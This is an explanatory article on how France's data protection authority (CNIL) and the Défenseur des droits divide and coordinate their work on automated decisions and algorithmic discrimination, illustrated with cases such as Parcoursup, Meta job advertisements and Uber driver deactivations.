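# How France's Défenseur des droits and the CNIL share work on algorithms

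## What can each body do about an automated decision?

In France, two independent public authorities take complaints from people who believe that software has treated them wrongly. The Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL) is the data protection authority. The Défenseur des droits (the Defender) is the constitutional ombudsman and also the equality body, which helps victims of discrimination. An automated decision is one that software makes, wholly or partly, about a person, such as offering a university place, rejecting a job application or blocking a driver's account. No French statute puts either authority in charge of automated decisions as a whole. Each handles them under a broader mandate, and the two mandates overlap.

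### Two mandates

Parliament created the CNIL, the older of the two bodies, through the data protection law of 6 January 1978. Since 2018 the CNIL has also enforced the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Its board has 18 members, including judges, members of parliament and outside experts. Marie-Laure Denis has chaired the CNIL since February 2019, and her current five-year term began in early 2024. According to the CNIL (2026), it received 20,150 complaints in 2025 and had 303 staff posts.

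The Defender has a firmer legal footing than the CNIL. It is the only independent administrative authority in the French Constitution (Article 71-1, added in 2008), and an organic law of 29 March 2011 sets out its powers. Two of its five fields of work matter most for algorithms: the rights of people who use public services, and discrimination by anyone, public or private. Its head serves a single six-year term, which nobody can revoke. François-Noël Buffet took over from Claire Hédon on 23 July 2026 (Défenseur des droits, 2026), two days after members of parliament backed his nomination by 43 votes to 39 (Clavier, 2026).

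The Défenseur des droits has a far larger caseload than the CNIL, but little of it concerns discrimination. Its *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026) reports 125,666 complaints for the year, of which about 115,000 involved public services and 6,362 involved discrimination. Neither authority's headline figures show how many complaints were about algorithms.

### Two questions about one algorithm

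The CNIL starts by checking whether an organisation had a lawful basis for using personal data, collected only what it needed for a stated purpose, and told the people concerned.

Article 22 of the GDPR also gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

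Article 47 of the 1978 law, the French counterpart, contains the same general ban. But as the GDPR allows national law to do, it lets public bodies decide individual cases by software alone under certain conditions. The software may not process sensitive data, such as data on ethnic origin, health or religion. The decision is void unless it carries a notice that an algorithm produced it. The public body must keep enough control of the system to explain to the person, in detail and in plain terms, how it worked in their case. It may never settle an administrative appeal by software alone. In June 2018 the Constitutional Council added that the administration may not rely solely on an algorithm that can rewrite its own rules without human control and validation.

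Whether Article 22 applies therefore depends largely on the meaning of "solely". An organisation cannot avoid the article just by having a person make the final decision. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The Defender first asks whether someone fared worse because of a ground that the law protects, such as sex, origin, disability or place of residence. Discrimination is direct when the ground itself is the reason for the treatment. Under the law of 27 May 2008, it is indirect when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice is liable to put a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless a legitimate aim justifies it and the means are necessary and appropriate. Indirect discrimination doesn't require intent, so it is the natural category for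 software that has learned a pattern from old data. Where a public body is involved, the Defender can also ask whether that body respected the user's rights, for example to an explanation or an appeal.

One algorithm can raise both data protection and equality questions. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights association, and other groups went to court over an algorithm used by the CNAF, the national family benefits fund. In their written submissions, they argue first that the fund breached Article 22 and processed data disproportionately, and then that the algorithm discriminates indirectly and directly. These are the claimants' arguments, not a court's findings.

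The two problems also differ in who has to prove what. A claimant in an ordinary French civil case must prove the facts. In a discrimination case, the claimant only has to present facts from which a court can presume discrimination. The defendant must then show that objective reasons, unrelated to any discrimination, justify what it did. This rule applies in civil and administrative courts but not in criminal trials, where the prosecution must prove guilt.

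This shift in the burden of proof is important for algorithms because a rejected applicant cannot see inside the software. A striking difference in outcomes between groups may be enough to create a presumption of discrimination. The employer must then show that its decision was not discriminatory, which is difficult if it cannot explain its own system.

### Powers compared

The CNIL can fine an organisation. The Defender cannot. Most of the other differences are ones of degree.

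| Power | CNIL | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | On site, online, through hearings or on documents | On-site checks and hearings |
| Access to documents | Can demand documents, data and programs | Can demand information from public bodies and companies, and can turn to a judge if they refuse |
| Orders | Binding orders to comply, with a daily penalty if needed; can restrict or stop data processing | Can order a party to act on an ignored recommendation by a deadline; the sanction is a public report |
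| Fines | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; none against the State | None of its own; can propose a settlement fine for criminal discrimination, subject to the prosecutor's approval |
| Recommendations | Guidance for organisations and opinions on draft laws | Individual or general, never binding |
| Mediation | No formal procedure, but it usually contacts the organisation after a complaint | Its main tool: 60,353 attempts in closed cases in 2025 |
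| Observations in court | Possible in data protection disputes | A regular practice: 120 decisions in 2025 |

After an inspection, the CNIL's president can close the file, issue a formal notice to comply, or refer the case to the sanctions committee, on which the president does not sit. In 2025 the CNIL carried out 323 inspections and imposed 83 sanctions, with fines totalling €486.8 million. Two fines, €325 million against Google and €150 million against the retailer Shein, account for nearly all of that total. Both dealt mainly with advertising cookies, so the total is a poor guide to the CNIL's activity on automated decisions.

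The CNIL must respect procedural rights when it imposes sanctions. In August 2025, the Constitutional Council ruled that the right to remain silent applies in CNIL sanction proceedings (Debaets, Palma-Amalric and Schmitz, 2026, *Autorités administratives indépendantes et libertés*). The right does not apply during earlier inspections.

The Defender has what its staff call a power to know and a power to make known. The first is partly enforceable, because obstructing an inquiry is a criminal offence. Debaets and colleagues note that the Defender may report a person to the prosecutor for ignoring a summons, though not for declining to answer a question. It can also bring in outsiders for technical work. After an alert from the CNIL, the Defender opened an inquiry on its own initiative into a French platform that pays people for small online tasks (decision 2025-086). It had a research team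 analyse the platform's algorithms, and the researchers found opaque certification and rating systems that could make workers lose points and therefore income. The Defender concluded that the platform discriminated in recruitment by nationality, bank location and residence, and that its operation risked discriminating indirectly against people in economic hardship.

The Défenseur des droits must then rely on persuasion or on a judge. Among the cases it closed in 2025, 72% of attempted mediations ended in an amicable settlement. But most of its complaints are about matters like residence permits and pensions, where an official can fix the problem by answering a letter. The rate is therefore a poor guide to how a company would respond to a request to rebuild its software.

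### A job applicant rejected by software

Suppose a woman from a poor suburb applies online for a job at a retail chain. Software scores every application, partly on the distance between the applicant's home and the shop. The chain rejects all applications below a threshold, and she gets her refusal within minutes.

If she takes the data protection route, she first asks the chain for her data and for meaningful information about the scoring. The chain normally has a month to answer. If it doesn't provide them, she can complain to the CNIL, whose inspectors can examine the software and its records. They would check whether anyone with the authority to change the outcome looked at her application. If nobody did, Article 22 applies, since the GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. The chain might argue that it had no other way to handle the volume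 of applications. Even if that argument succeeded, the chain would still have to give her a human review if she asked for one. The CNIL could order the chain to change its procedure, and fine it. The fine would go to the State, and she would have to sue for compensation.

A discrimination complaint needs different evidence, because her own rejection proves little. Rejection rates by neighbourhood would help, as would a test using pairs of applications that differ only in the address. The Defender can ask the chain for figures she could not get herself. If they show that the distance criterion disproportionately disadvantages applicants of a particular origin, the chain has to justify it. Punctuality might be a legitimate aim, but the chain would also have to show that a distance cut-off is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue it. The Defender could then try mediation, recommend that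 the chain drop the criterion and compensate her, or submit its analysis to an employment tribunal, which can award damages.

The example is hypothetical, but both authorities know the risk. In a contribution to a national report on racism, the CNIL (2024) warned that recruitment profiling can link seemingly harmless variables to discriminatory ones, such as place of residence to real or supposed ethnicity.

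Fixing one problem may not fix the other. If the chain has a recruiter properly review each score, it resolves its Article 22 problem, but the distance criterion still excludes the same people. Removing the criterion would end that exclusion but leave the Article 22 problem in place if refusals stayed automatic. She can complain to both authorities, and in a case like this she probably should.

In a survey that the Défenseur des droits cites, only 4% of people who had experienced discrimination while looking for work had contacted an association, a lawyer, the Défenseur, the police or the courts. Fear of lacking proof was one reason the others had not. When an employer uses scoring software, applicants may not even know that they have been discriminated against.

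### University admissions

A real case involving the French higher education ministry followed the same sequence. Until 2017, the ministry allocated university places through a platform called Admission Post-Bac (APB). For non-selective courses with too many applicants, software alone decided who received an offer. It ranked candidates by home address, family situation and order of preference, then drew lots between those still tied.

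In a formal notice dated 30 August 2017 (decision 2017-053), the CNIL's president objected that the ministry was using software alone to take decisions with legal effects, which the forerunner of Article 47 already prohibited. The ministry also told candidates too little about the use of their data and did not give those who asked precise information about how the algorithm worked. It had three months to comply. The notice was not a sanction, and no fine could have followed, because the CNIL cannot fine the State. This largely removes the main difference in power between the two authorities for public-sector algorithms.

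Parcoursup replaced APB in 2018 and brought people back into the process. Committees at each institution now assess applications, and many use their own scoring tools to produce a first ranking. This change partly met the CNIL's objection, and the debate shifted to issues within the Defender's remit. In decisions 2018-323 (December 2018) and 2019-021 (January 2019), the Defender addressed the support that candidates with disabilities needed and the secrecy around the committees' methods. It recommended that the ministry have institutions publish how they assess applications, including any algorithmic processing. It also warned that using an applicant's secondary school to separate candidates could amount to discrimination if it led to exclusion on that basis.

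None of this bound the ministry. In April 2020, the Constitutional Council issued a binding ruling that institutions must publish their criteria after each admissions round and state how far they used algorithms.

### Job advertisements on Facebook

The Facebook case was about discrimination from the start. Campaign groups bought job advertisements on the platform and let its algorithm choose the audience. Women made up 94% of the people who saw an advertisement for a childcare job, and men made up 85% of those who saw one for a pilot job. The Défenseur des droits reports these results in its summary of decision 2025-182. It does not name the platform there, but the facts match those in a ruling of 10 October 2025 against Facebook's owner, Meta.

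The Defender treated the figures as enough to presume indirect sex discrimination. Men were less likely to see openings in mostly female occupations, and women in mostly male ones, which further disadvantaged women where those jobs paid better. The Defender gave Meta three months to take measures to make its delivery of job advertisements non-discriminatory. The company rejected the ruling, according to NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*.

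Meta had earlier argued that it does not let advertisers target job advertisements by gender. That may well be true, but the complaint was about the choices Facebook's own system makes when an advertiser has set no such preference. The Dutch equality body, ruling on a parallel complaint, also found that Meta had failed to rebut the presumption, according to *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination* by Prakken d'Oliveira, the complainants' lawyers. It held that Meta had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and had not shown that it did so. Because the burden of proof had shifted to Meta, the campaigners never had to explain how the algorithm reached its results.

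The CNIL also received a complaint. Global Witness, the organisation behind the tests, lists both French authorities as recipients in a text that the AI Incident Database reproduces. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta for alleged gender discrimination* records complaints to human rights and data protection authorities in France and the Netherlands. It is unclear what happened to the CNIL complaint. Meta has its European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish authority would normally take the lead under the GDPR.

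### Uber and the cross-border rule

In 2020, for example, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, complained to the CNIL about Uber on behalf of more than 170 drivers, and it added to the complaint in 2021. Among other things, the drivers objected that Uber's software had cut them off from the platform, temporarily or permanently.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority, not the CNIL, decided the case. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop" for cross-border data processing, the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads the investigation and adopts the decision, and Uber's main EU establishment is in Amsterdam. The CNIL therefore forwarded the complaint to the Dutch authority, which opened its investigation in April 2021, according to Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million*. The CNIL remained the drivers' point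 of contact, took part in the checks and the analysis of the evidence, and then examined the Dutch draft decision. An authority in that position can formally object to the draft. If the authorities cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, where they all sit, settles the dispute with a binding decision.

The Dutch authority fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in July 2024 for transferring their data outside the EU. In August 2026 it fined Uber a further €824.99 million over automated decisions. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) summarises the authority's reasoning. Uber had deactivated accounts with no human involvement, temporarily for suspected fraud and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. This affected drivers significantly because they lost their income while their accounts were blocked.

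Uber disputes a central part of this. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber plans to appeal, and that appeals often reduce or overturn such fines. The fine would be the second largest under the GDPR so far, but it came about six years after the first complaint, for events between 2018 and 2022. Drivers who want compensation will have to bring a separate claim.

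The Défenseur des droits is not bound by that rule. It addressed its Facebook recommendations directly to Meta Ireland and Facebook France, without waiting for an authority in Dublin. It could decide its own case under French discrimination law, but it could not impose a fine to enforce the result.

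## How have the two bodies worked together on algorithms?

The CNIL and the Defender published a joint guide on measuring equal opportunity in 2012 and held an expert seminar on algorithms in 2020. They also alert each other to individual cases. Several legal provisions link the two authorities, but none mentions algorithms.

### The Defender's seat at the CNIL

The main link is a seat on the CNIL's board, which the Defender has had since the office was created. The Journal officiel's *LOI no 2011-334 du 29 mars 2011 relative au Défenseur des droits* (2011), an ordinary law from the same day as the organic law, lets the Defender or a representative sit on the board and speak, but not vote. Article 9 of the rewritten data protection law, which took effect in June 2019, has the same sentence, as the annotated edition in AFCDP's *Protection des données personnelles Tome 3* shows.

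The board meets weekly. According to the CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026), it spends much of that time on draft laws and decrees sent by the government for an opinion, and also examines guidelines and recommendations. The Defender can therefore comment on a planned government database before the CNIL settles its position. The Defender has no such influence over fines, because sanctions are decided by six people whom the board elects from among its own members.

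The CNIL has no corresponding seat at the Defender's office. *LOI organique no 2011-333 du 29 mars 2011* (Journal officiel, 2011) sets up a panel to advise the Defender on discrimination, but the presidents of the two houses of parliament and the heads of the two highest courts choose its outside members.

Article 9 of the organic law lets the Defender take part in the CNIL's work whenever it asks to. The article also lets the Defender attach its own observations when it passes a complaint to another independent authority that protects rights, and ask what came of them. The article sets no deadline for a reply and doesn't oblige the other authority to follow the observations.

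The Defender can also demand confidential information about the facts of a case, with exceptions for matters such as defence and state security, so the CNIL would probably struggle to withhold a file from it. Under Article 8 of the 1978 law, the CNIL can in turn help another independent authority with data protection if asked.

### Agreements and referrals

The two bodies also signed a coordination agreement on a 16 January some time after 2011, according to Gelly's *FRANCE—Whistleblowing Systems To Be Reviewed by the “Défenseur des Droits”*. The agreement does not seem to be available online, so it is unclear whether it is still in force, what terms it sets for referring complaints and sharing information, and whether it mentions algorithms. Gelly adds that in 2011 there was talk of making the Defender the data protection supervisor.

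The CNIL's arrangements with some other regulators are easier to trace. On 27 June 2024 it signed the *Convention encadrant la coopération pour la mise en œuvre du règlement* with Arcom, which regulates broadcasting and online platforms, and the DGCCRF, the economy ministry's directorate for consumer protection and fraud control. The agreement covers the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. According to the CNIL, it specifies how the three bodies share information, for example when a platform user complains.

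The Defender is not a party to the published agreement under which a complaint about how a platform targets advertisements can move between three authorities, so a complaint that the same targeting discriminates has no equivalent route to the Defender. The CNIL's list of its notable partnerships in 2025 also leaves out the Defender, although it includes the competition authority, the national bar council and a public financial institution. The list is a selection, so this doesn't mean that contact has stopped.

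The two authorities contact each other about individual cases. In March 2020 the president of FNAIM, the French estate agents' federation, announced a shared file of tenants who had missed rent payments. Such a file could shut people with money problems out of housing, and the Defender asked the CNIL about it, according to the CNIL's contribution to a national report on racism (CNIL, 2022). More recently, an alert from the CNIL led the Defender to investigate the platform for small online tasks (decision 2025-086). These two examples show that referrals go in both directions, but not how common they are.

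### The 2020 seminar

On 28 and 29 May 2020 the Defender, in partnership with the CNIL, held a seminar on algorithms, bias and discrimination with specialists from several disciplines. The CNIL had already published a report on the ethics of algorithms in 2017, and the Defender had issued a guide to recruiting with digital tools in 2015. The seminar led to a ten-page paper, "Algorithmes : prévenir l'automatisation des discriminations". Its English version is the Defender of Rights' *Algorithms* (2020).

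It is safest to call this a Defender's paper made with the CNIL's help, though later accounts call it a joint declaration or a co-written report, which is not quite right. The cover carries the Defender's name and, below the title, the words "In partnership with the CNIL". In the headline of the press release, the Défenseur des droits' *Algorithmes et discriminations* (2020), the Defender likewise calls for collective action "with the CNIL", and the French verb is singular. The CNIL clearly shared the concern, but the recommendations are in the Defender's name alone and are not CNIL policy.

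### How bias gets into an algorithm

Some bias is deliberate, as when a designer includes a prohibited ground among the criteria. The law allows certain grounds in certain settings, such as age for a bank loan, if their use is proportionate to a legitimate aim. The Defender of Rights maintains that sex and origin can never be lawful criteria. Most of the paper deals with less visible causes of bias, which can arise at any stage from defining the software's purpose to maintaining it.

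Unrepresentative data is one of the most common sources of bias. If developers train a facial recognition system mainly on pictures of white men, it learns to recognise white men best. The paper cites research by Joy Buolamwini of MIT, who found error rates of 1% for lighter-skinned men and 35% for darker-skinned women.

Accurate data can also cause harm, because it records past discrimination. Women are underrepresented in employment data and tend to hold lower-paid positions. A recruitment algorithm trained on such data may rate women as less productive and reject them.

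Deleting the column marked "sex" or "origin" does not solve this, because a learning algorithm finds combinations of details that predict a result, and several innocuous details can together identify a protected group. The American retailer Target built a model that identified pregnant customers from their purchases of 25 products. An employer's software could screen out pregnant applicants in the same way, even if nobody at the company intended it to.

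Some systems also produce the data that later confirms their predictions. PredPol, a program that many police forces have used, directs patrols to places it rates as higher risk based on past crime records. If police have watched certain neighbourhoods more closely, those neighbourhoods have more recorded offences. The software sends more patrols there, the patrols find more offences, and the new records reinforce the pattern. An audit before launch may miss this bias because it grows with use.

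Researchers can often see these effects only by comparing whole groups. The Defender also points out that software applies the same bias to everybody, whereas a prejudiced person applies it inconsistently.

The paper's Dutch example shows how close the two authorities' fields are. Associations sued the Dutch state over SyRI, a system for predicting benefit and tax fraud. The government admitted in court that SyRI targeted districts with many benefit recipients, although there was no evidence of more fraud there. In February 2020 the court in The Hague ordered the state to stop using it. Many people would call the practice discriminatory, but the judges relied on the right to privacy and the system's lack of transparency.

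### What the Defender recommended

The paper often doesn't specify who should carry out its recommendations and addresses them to "public authorities" in general. Several of its proposals would need new legislation. Much of what has happened since comes from the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The law's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education or access to benefits.

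| Recommendation | Who would have to act | Later developments |
|---|---|---|
| Train the people who design, buy and use algorithms | IT and data professions, employers, public bodies | The two authorities wrote a sheet for the CNIL's 2023 recruitment guide |
| Study bias in Europe and develop ways to prevent it | Public research bodies, public purchasers | The Defender had researchers analyse a platform's algorithms in decision 2025-086 |
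| Extend duties to inform and explain to all algorithms, public or private | Lawmakers, by implication | The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems |
| Let third parties see the criteria | Lawmakers, by implication | The AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk systems, with only a short description of each |
| Assess discriminatory effects before launch | Lawmakers, by implication | The AI Act requires a fundamental rights assessment from public bodies and some private ones |
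| Monitor effects after launch | Lawmakers, by implication | The AI Act requires developers to monitor high-risk systems in use |

Many governments and organisations shaped the AI Act, so it should not be credited to the Defender's paper. The Act also only partly matches what the paper proposed. The Defender wanted duties to cover algorithms in general, including those that use no personal data. The Act leaves out software that only follows rules written by people, even though a crude points system can discriminate as effectively as a sophisticated model.

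The recommendation on impact assessments would have built on data protection law, the CNIL's field. Article 35 of the GDPR requires organisations to assess the risks to people's rights before they start certain kinds of data processing. The Defender proposed either adding discrimination to that assessment explicitly or making the assessment compulsory for every algorithm. It pointed to Canada, where federal institutions have had to carry out such checks since April 2020. The AI Act took a narrower approach, under which a private retailer that buys recruitment software, for example, doesn't normally have to do a fundamental rights assessment.

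The paper also warned that human intervention in automated decisions must be more than symbolic. The Defender returned to this in a November 2024 report on algorithms and AI in public services, which also dealt with transparency for users. Human intervention is largely a matter for the CNIL, which enforces the limits on decisions that software makes alone.

In 2020 the Defender promised to continue its work on algorithms with the CNIL and other partners. Their publicly visible joint work since then has been modest. Debaets and colleagues mention a human rights conference on 4 November 2025 in which both bodies took part, but its theme was the rule of law.

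### Testing for discrimination without sensitive data

The hardest problem the two authorities share is finding evidence of discrimination. Knowing people's origins helps to establish whether an algorithm treats them differently on that basis. But ethnic origin is sensitive data, and the GDPR and Article 6 of the 1978 law forbid organisations to process it, with limited exceptions. This protects people from discrimination, but it can also make discrimination harder to detect.

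The difficulty arises for only some grounds of discrimination. Sex and age are not sensitive data under the GDPR, which is one reason the campaigners in the Facebook case could measure who saw each job advertisement. Discrimination based on origin, disability or religion is much harder to test for.

In the earlier example of the retail chain, suppose 400 applicants live in poor neighbourhoods and 120 of them pass the software's threshold, while 300 of the other 600 pass. The pass rates are 30% and 50%. The chain can work this out from postcodes alone, and the gap is large enough to need an explanation. But the chain can't tell whether applicants of North African origin do worse than others in the same neighbourhood.

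It could guess origin from surnames. This is unreliable, and it probably doesn't avoid the ban either, because in August 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that data count as sensitive if someone can deduce a sensitive trait from them. Paired tests with invented applications are safer because they use no real person's data. But they cover only the details that the tester thinks of changing, so they may miss a bias that comes from an unexpected combination.

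The French Labour Code further restricts employers, who may ask job applicants only for information that has a direct and necessary link with the job or with their ability to do it. An employer therefore can't simply add a question about religion to the application form to check its software later. The sheet that the CNIL and the Defender wrote for the 2023 recruitment guide is for recruiters who work under this rule.

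The rules allow more in surveys of existing staff. In their 2012 guide *Mesurer pour progresser vers l'égalité des chances*, the CNIL and the Défenseur des droits argued that organisations must measure discrimination to fight it. The guide had to respect the Constitutional Council's ruling of 15 November 2007 that studies of diversity may use objective data but may not be based on ethnic origin or race. The Council's commentary on the ruling gave a person's name, geographical origin and previous nationality as examples of objective data.

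The CNIL has kept to this position. Its draft recommendation on measuring diversity at work (2024) and the final version (2025) both rule out collecting data on a person's real or supposed ethno-racial origin. The CNIL presents both as a continuation of the 2012 guide. It also says that surveys need privacy safeguards to succeed, since employees are more likely to take part in a survey they trust.

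These documents cover workforce surveys, not software audits, but they indicate what data an auditor in France could reasonably use. Comparing an algorithm's results by place of birth or former nationality is easier to defend than sorting people into ethnic categories, but less precise. French-born grandchildren of immigrants may face discrimination because of their names or appearance, yet their birthplace and nationality would not identify them.

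The AI Act contains an exception for this kind of testing. Article 10(5) of the original 2024 text allowed the developer of a high-risk system to process sensitive data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The developer first had to establish that it could not do this with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It also had to restrict access and reuse, keep the data from other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it had corrected the bias.

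The 2026 amendment moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to the developers and users of other AI systems. In the example, both the retail chain and the company that sold it the software can rely on it. The European Commission had proposed relaxing the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary", but the Parliament and the Council kept the stricter wording.

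The exception permits the use of sensitive data, but somebody still has to collect them, and applicants may not want to tell a potential employer about their health or religion. The 2007 ruling further complicates the use of data on ethnic origin. It concerned statistical studies, and EU law normally takes precedence over national law, so a developer could argue that the ruling doesn't prevent an audit under the AI Act, but it is uncertain whether a French court would agree. The ruling doesn't cover disability, so the exception may be most useful in France for data on disability.

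## What did the CNIL's AI service and 2023 action plan add?

Examining an algorithm takes engineers as well as lawyers. The CNIL announced an AI service on 26 January 2023 and published an AI action plan on 16 May 2023. It has since written detailed guidance on building AI systems with personal data, helped a few public bodies with their projects and released some experimental tools, but it has done much less on discrimination.

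### The AI service

The service began with five people, a mix of lawyers and specialised engineers. It belonged to the technology and innovation directorate, whose head, Bertrand Pailhès, had coordinated France's national AI strategy. The CNIL (2023) gave the service four tasks: improve understanding of AI systems, build expertise on privacy risks, prepare for the AI Act (which the EU was still negotiating) and develop contacts with researchers and companies.

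The service has no decision-making powers of its own. Its staff help the legal directorate write guidance and answer government requests for advice. They also support colleagues who investigate complaints or prepare corrective measures, and they run experiments with LINC, the CNIL's digital innovation laboratory.

By May 2026 the service had grown from five people to six, about 2% of the CNIL's staff. Marie-Laure Denis writes in the CNIL's annual report for 2025 that the service will need reinforcement. The wider directorate, which now has "artificial intelligence" in its name, employs 11% of the staff, or about 33 people.

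### Understanding AI systems

The CNIL's 2023 action plan, *Artificial intelligence*, sets out four strands of work: understanding AI systems, guiding their development, supporting the sector, and auditing systems while protecting people. Much of the plan concerns generative AI, software that produces text, images or other content. ChatGPT had been public for less than six months when the plan appeared.

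Under the plan's first strand, the CNIL promised to study topics such as the collection of public data from websites, the reuse of what people type into chatbots, and security. LINC published a dossier on generative AI to go with the plan. In July 2025, LINC released the first results of its research on explainability, the field that tries to explain an AI system's predictions or decisions. The CNIL and France's Council for AI and Digital Technology later published a note on AI agents, which Digital Policy Alert's *note on the risks of agentic AI for personal data protection* dates to 20 July 2026.

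The CNIL already enforces public bodies' duty to explain fully automated decisions, and the explainability research is relevant to that duty. But LINC has partly been studying the social and institutional conditions in which explanation methods develop, which is only distantly related to giving a rejected applicant a usable answer.

### Guidance for developers

The second strand has produced the most. Companies had told the CNIL that they didn't know how the GDPR applied to AI, especially to training generative models. The CNIL promised a series of publications from summer 2023. Its first sheets were open for consultation until 16 November that year, according to OpenDataFrance's *La CNIL ouvre une consultation sur la constitution de bases de données*. By the end of 2025, the CNIL had completed 13 sheets and a checklist.

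The sheets cover the stages of building a system, starting with which legal rules apply. A June 2025 sheet covers "legitimate interest", a legal basis that developers often use instead of asking for consent. The developer's interest must be legitimate, the data processing must be necessary for it, and the effect on people's rights and interests must not be disproportionate. Two sheets from February 2025 explain how to inform people whose data a model may have memorised, and how to handle their requests for access, correction or erasure.

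These sheets mostly cover the stages before an algorithm affects anyone. When the CNIL launched the work in January 2023, it expressly left out the stage at which an organisation uses a finished system. It has since explained that it started with design because developers were asking for help and because privacy safeguards work better if they are built in early. That order is reasonable, but it means that a company training a recruitment model got detailed advice before the retail chain that uses the model to reject applicants.

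In June 2025 the CNIL published two sets of questions and answers on AI in schools, one for teachers and the other for those legally responsible for the data, such as head teachers and the ministry.

### The sandbox

The sandbox is the main part of the third strand, support for the sector. The CNIL has no power to suspend data protection law, even temporarily, as Denis explained in written answers in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de Mme Marie-Laure Denis en vue de sa nomination* (2024). Its sandbox therefore does not let companies test products under relaxed rules, as sandboxes in some fields do.

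Participants get about six months of advice from a team of lawyers, engineers or AI analysts. The team agrees priorities with the organisation, checks its legal and technical reasoning, and may run workshops or review documents. At the end, it gives the organisation written recommendations. The CNIL then publishes the general lessons, since it can help only a few of the 25 to 60 organisations that apply to each call.

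In July 2023, after earlier rounds on health and education, the CNIL opened a round on AI in public services with room for three projects. It selected four and offered help to four others. Its 2025 annual report describes three that it supported in 2024: a personalised advice project at France Travail (the public employment service) and projects by the Nantes metropolitan authority and the Paris transport operator RATP. The CNIL published the lessons in April 2025.

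One subject of the sandbox was what makes human intervention in a decision meaningful, which the Defender had also raised in 2020. The sandbox gave the CNIL a chance to address this before a system had harmed anyone. However, participation is voluntary, and an organisation with a doubtful algorithm has little reason to apply. There is also little evidence of success. Denis said that participants were satisfied and stayed in contact, which shows that organisations like the help but not that the people affected by their systems fare better.

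Before the 2024 Paris Olympics, the CNIL also advised suppliers of "augmented" cameras, whose software analyses images in real time. Parliament had authorised a trial of these cameras to detect predefined events without facial recognition.

### Inspections and audit tools

For the fourth strand, the CNIL promised tools to audit AI systems and named three priorities for its 2023 checks: augmented cameras, AI used against fraud (including social security fraud), and complaints. It had already received several complaints about OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and opened an investigation.

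The results on cameras are the easiest to trace. Denis told members of parliament that the CNIL had received about 20 complaints and carried out about ten inspections during the Olympics, some of them on other matters such as QR codes for access to venues. It made further checks afterwards. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 24* (2025), she said that it had found no breach and that the operators had kept to the authorised uses and deleted the data.

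Denis also said that 50% to 70% of alerts were false for tasks such as spotting weapons or people who had fallen. A system can therefore comply with data protection law and still work badly. She did not mention any check on whether false alerts affected some groups more than others.

The CNIL was stricter in Nice, where the city wanted software to detect vehicles parked illegally outside schools. In May 2025 it found the system unlawful. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, rejected the city's challenge in January 2026. The court held that the law allowed cameras on public roads but not systematic automated analysis of their images.

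It is unclear what the inspections of anti-fraud systems found, or how the OpenAI investigation ended.

In June 2025 the CNIL launched PANAME with the national cybersecurity agency, the research institute Inria and PEReN, the state's centre of expertise on digital regulation. The partners are developing a software library to test whether an AI model processes personal data. The result can determine whether the GDPR applies to the model, because models may memorise some of their training data.

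The other tool, Genmod, traces the family tree of open-source models, which anyone can download, modify and republish. If a model has memorised someone's data, models derived from it may have too, and the person would need to find those models to have the data erased. The AI service built Genmod with LINC. The CNIL released it as an experiment in December 2025 and updated it in August 2026.

### Priorities since 2025

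The CNIL's strategic plan for 2025–2028, published in January 2025, has four priorities, including AI, the protection of children online and cybersecurity. AI work therefore continues, but it competes with more urgent demands. The CNIL intends to devote half of its 2026 inspections and enforcement to data security, according to Digital Watch's *CNIL reports record complaints and data breaches*.

The CNIL's support programme for 2026 deals more directly with the use of AI than the earlier sheets did. Digital Watch's *French data protection authority sets out 2026 GDPR and AI guidance agenda* reports that the CNIL plans to finish work on AI in the workplace and in health, including the risk of bias and safeguards for employees and patients. It also plans to clarify how the GDPR applies to models that contain personal data. The programme is indicative, so the CNIL may still change it.

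*CNIL 2026 Priorities* (2026), by the consultancy DPO Consulting, also lists recruitment as one of three priority topics for inspections in 2026. Inspectors will check whether employers follow the CNIL's 2023 recruitment guide, which includes the sheet written with the Defender. These checks could be the most direct link yet between the CNIL's enforcement and discrimination in hiring, though they cover candidates' data in general, not just algorithms.

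### How far the work reaches discrimination

The CNIL refers to discrimination twice in the action plan. Its list of questions to study includes "the protection against bias and discrimination that may occur". At the end of the guidance strand, it says it is continuing its ethical reflections on several subjects, including "the prevention and correction of biases and discrimination". Neither passage comes with a deadline or a specific publication, unlike the promised work on training data. The plan doesn't mention the Defender.

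About a year later, the CNIL (2024) gave the Defender a larger place in its contribution to the national report on racism. It said it would discuss with the Defender what to require of developers so that their data are representative, and how they may use sensitive data to detect bias. It also planned to develop methods for inspecting complex systems, and singled out the Defender as a partner. The two bodies were already working together on the risks of collecting certain information for credit scoring.

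These were statements of intent, and the tools released since deal with privacy. The Defender is not a partner in PANAME. Neither a test for memorised data nor Genmod can be used to check whether a recruitment model rejects more women than men.

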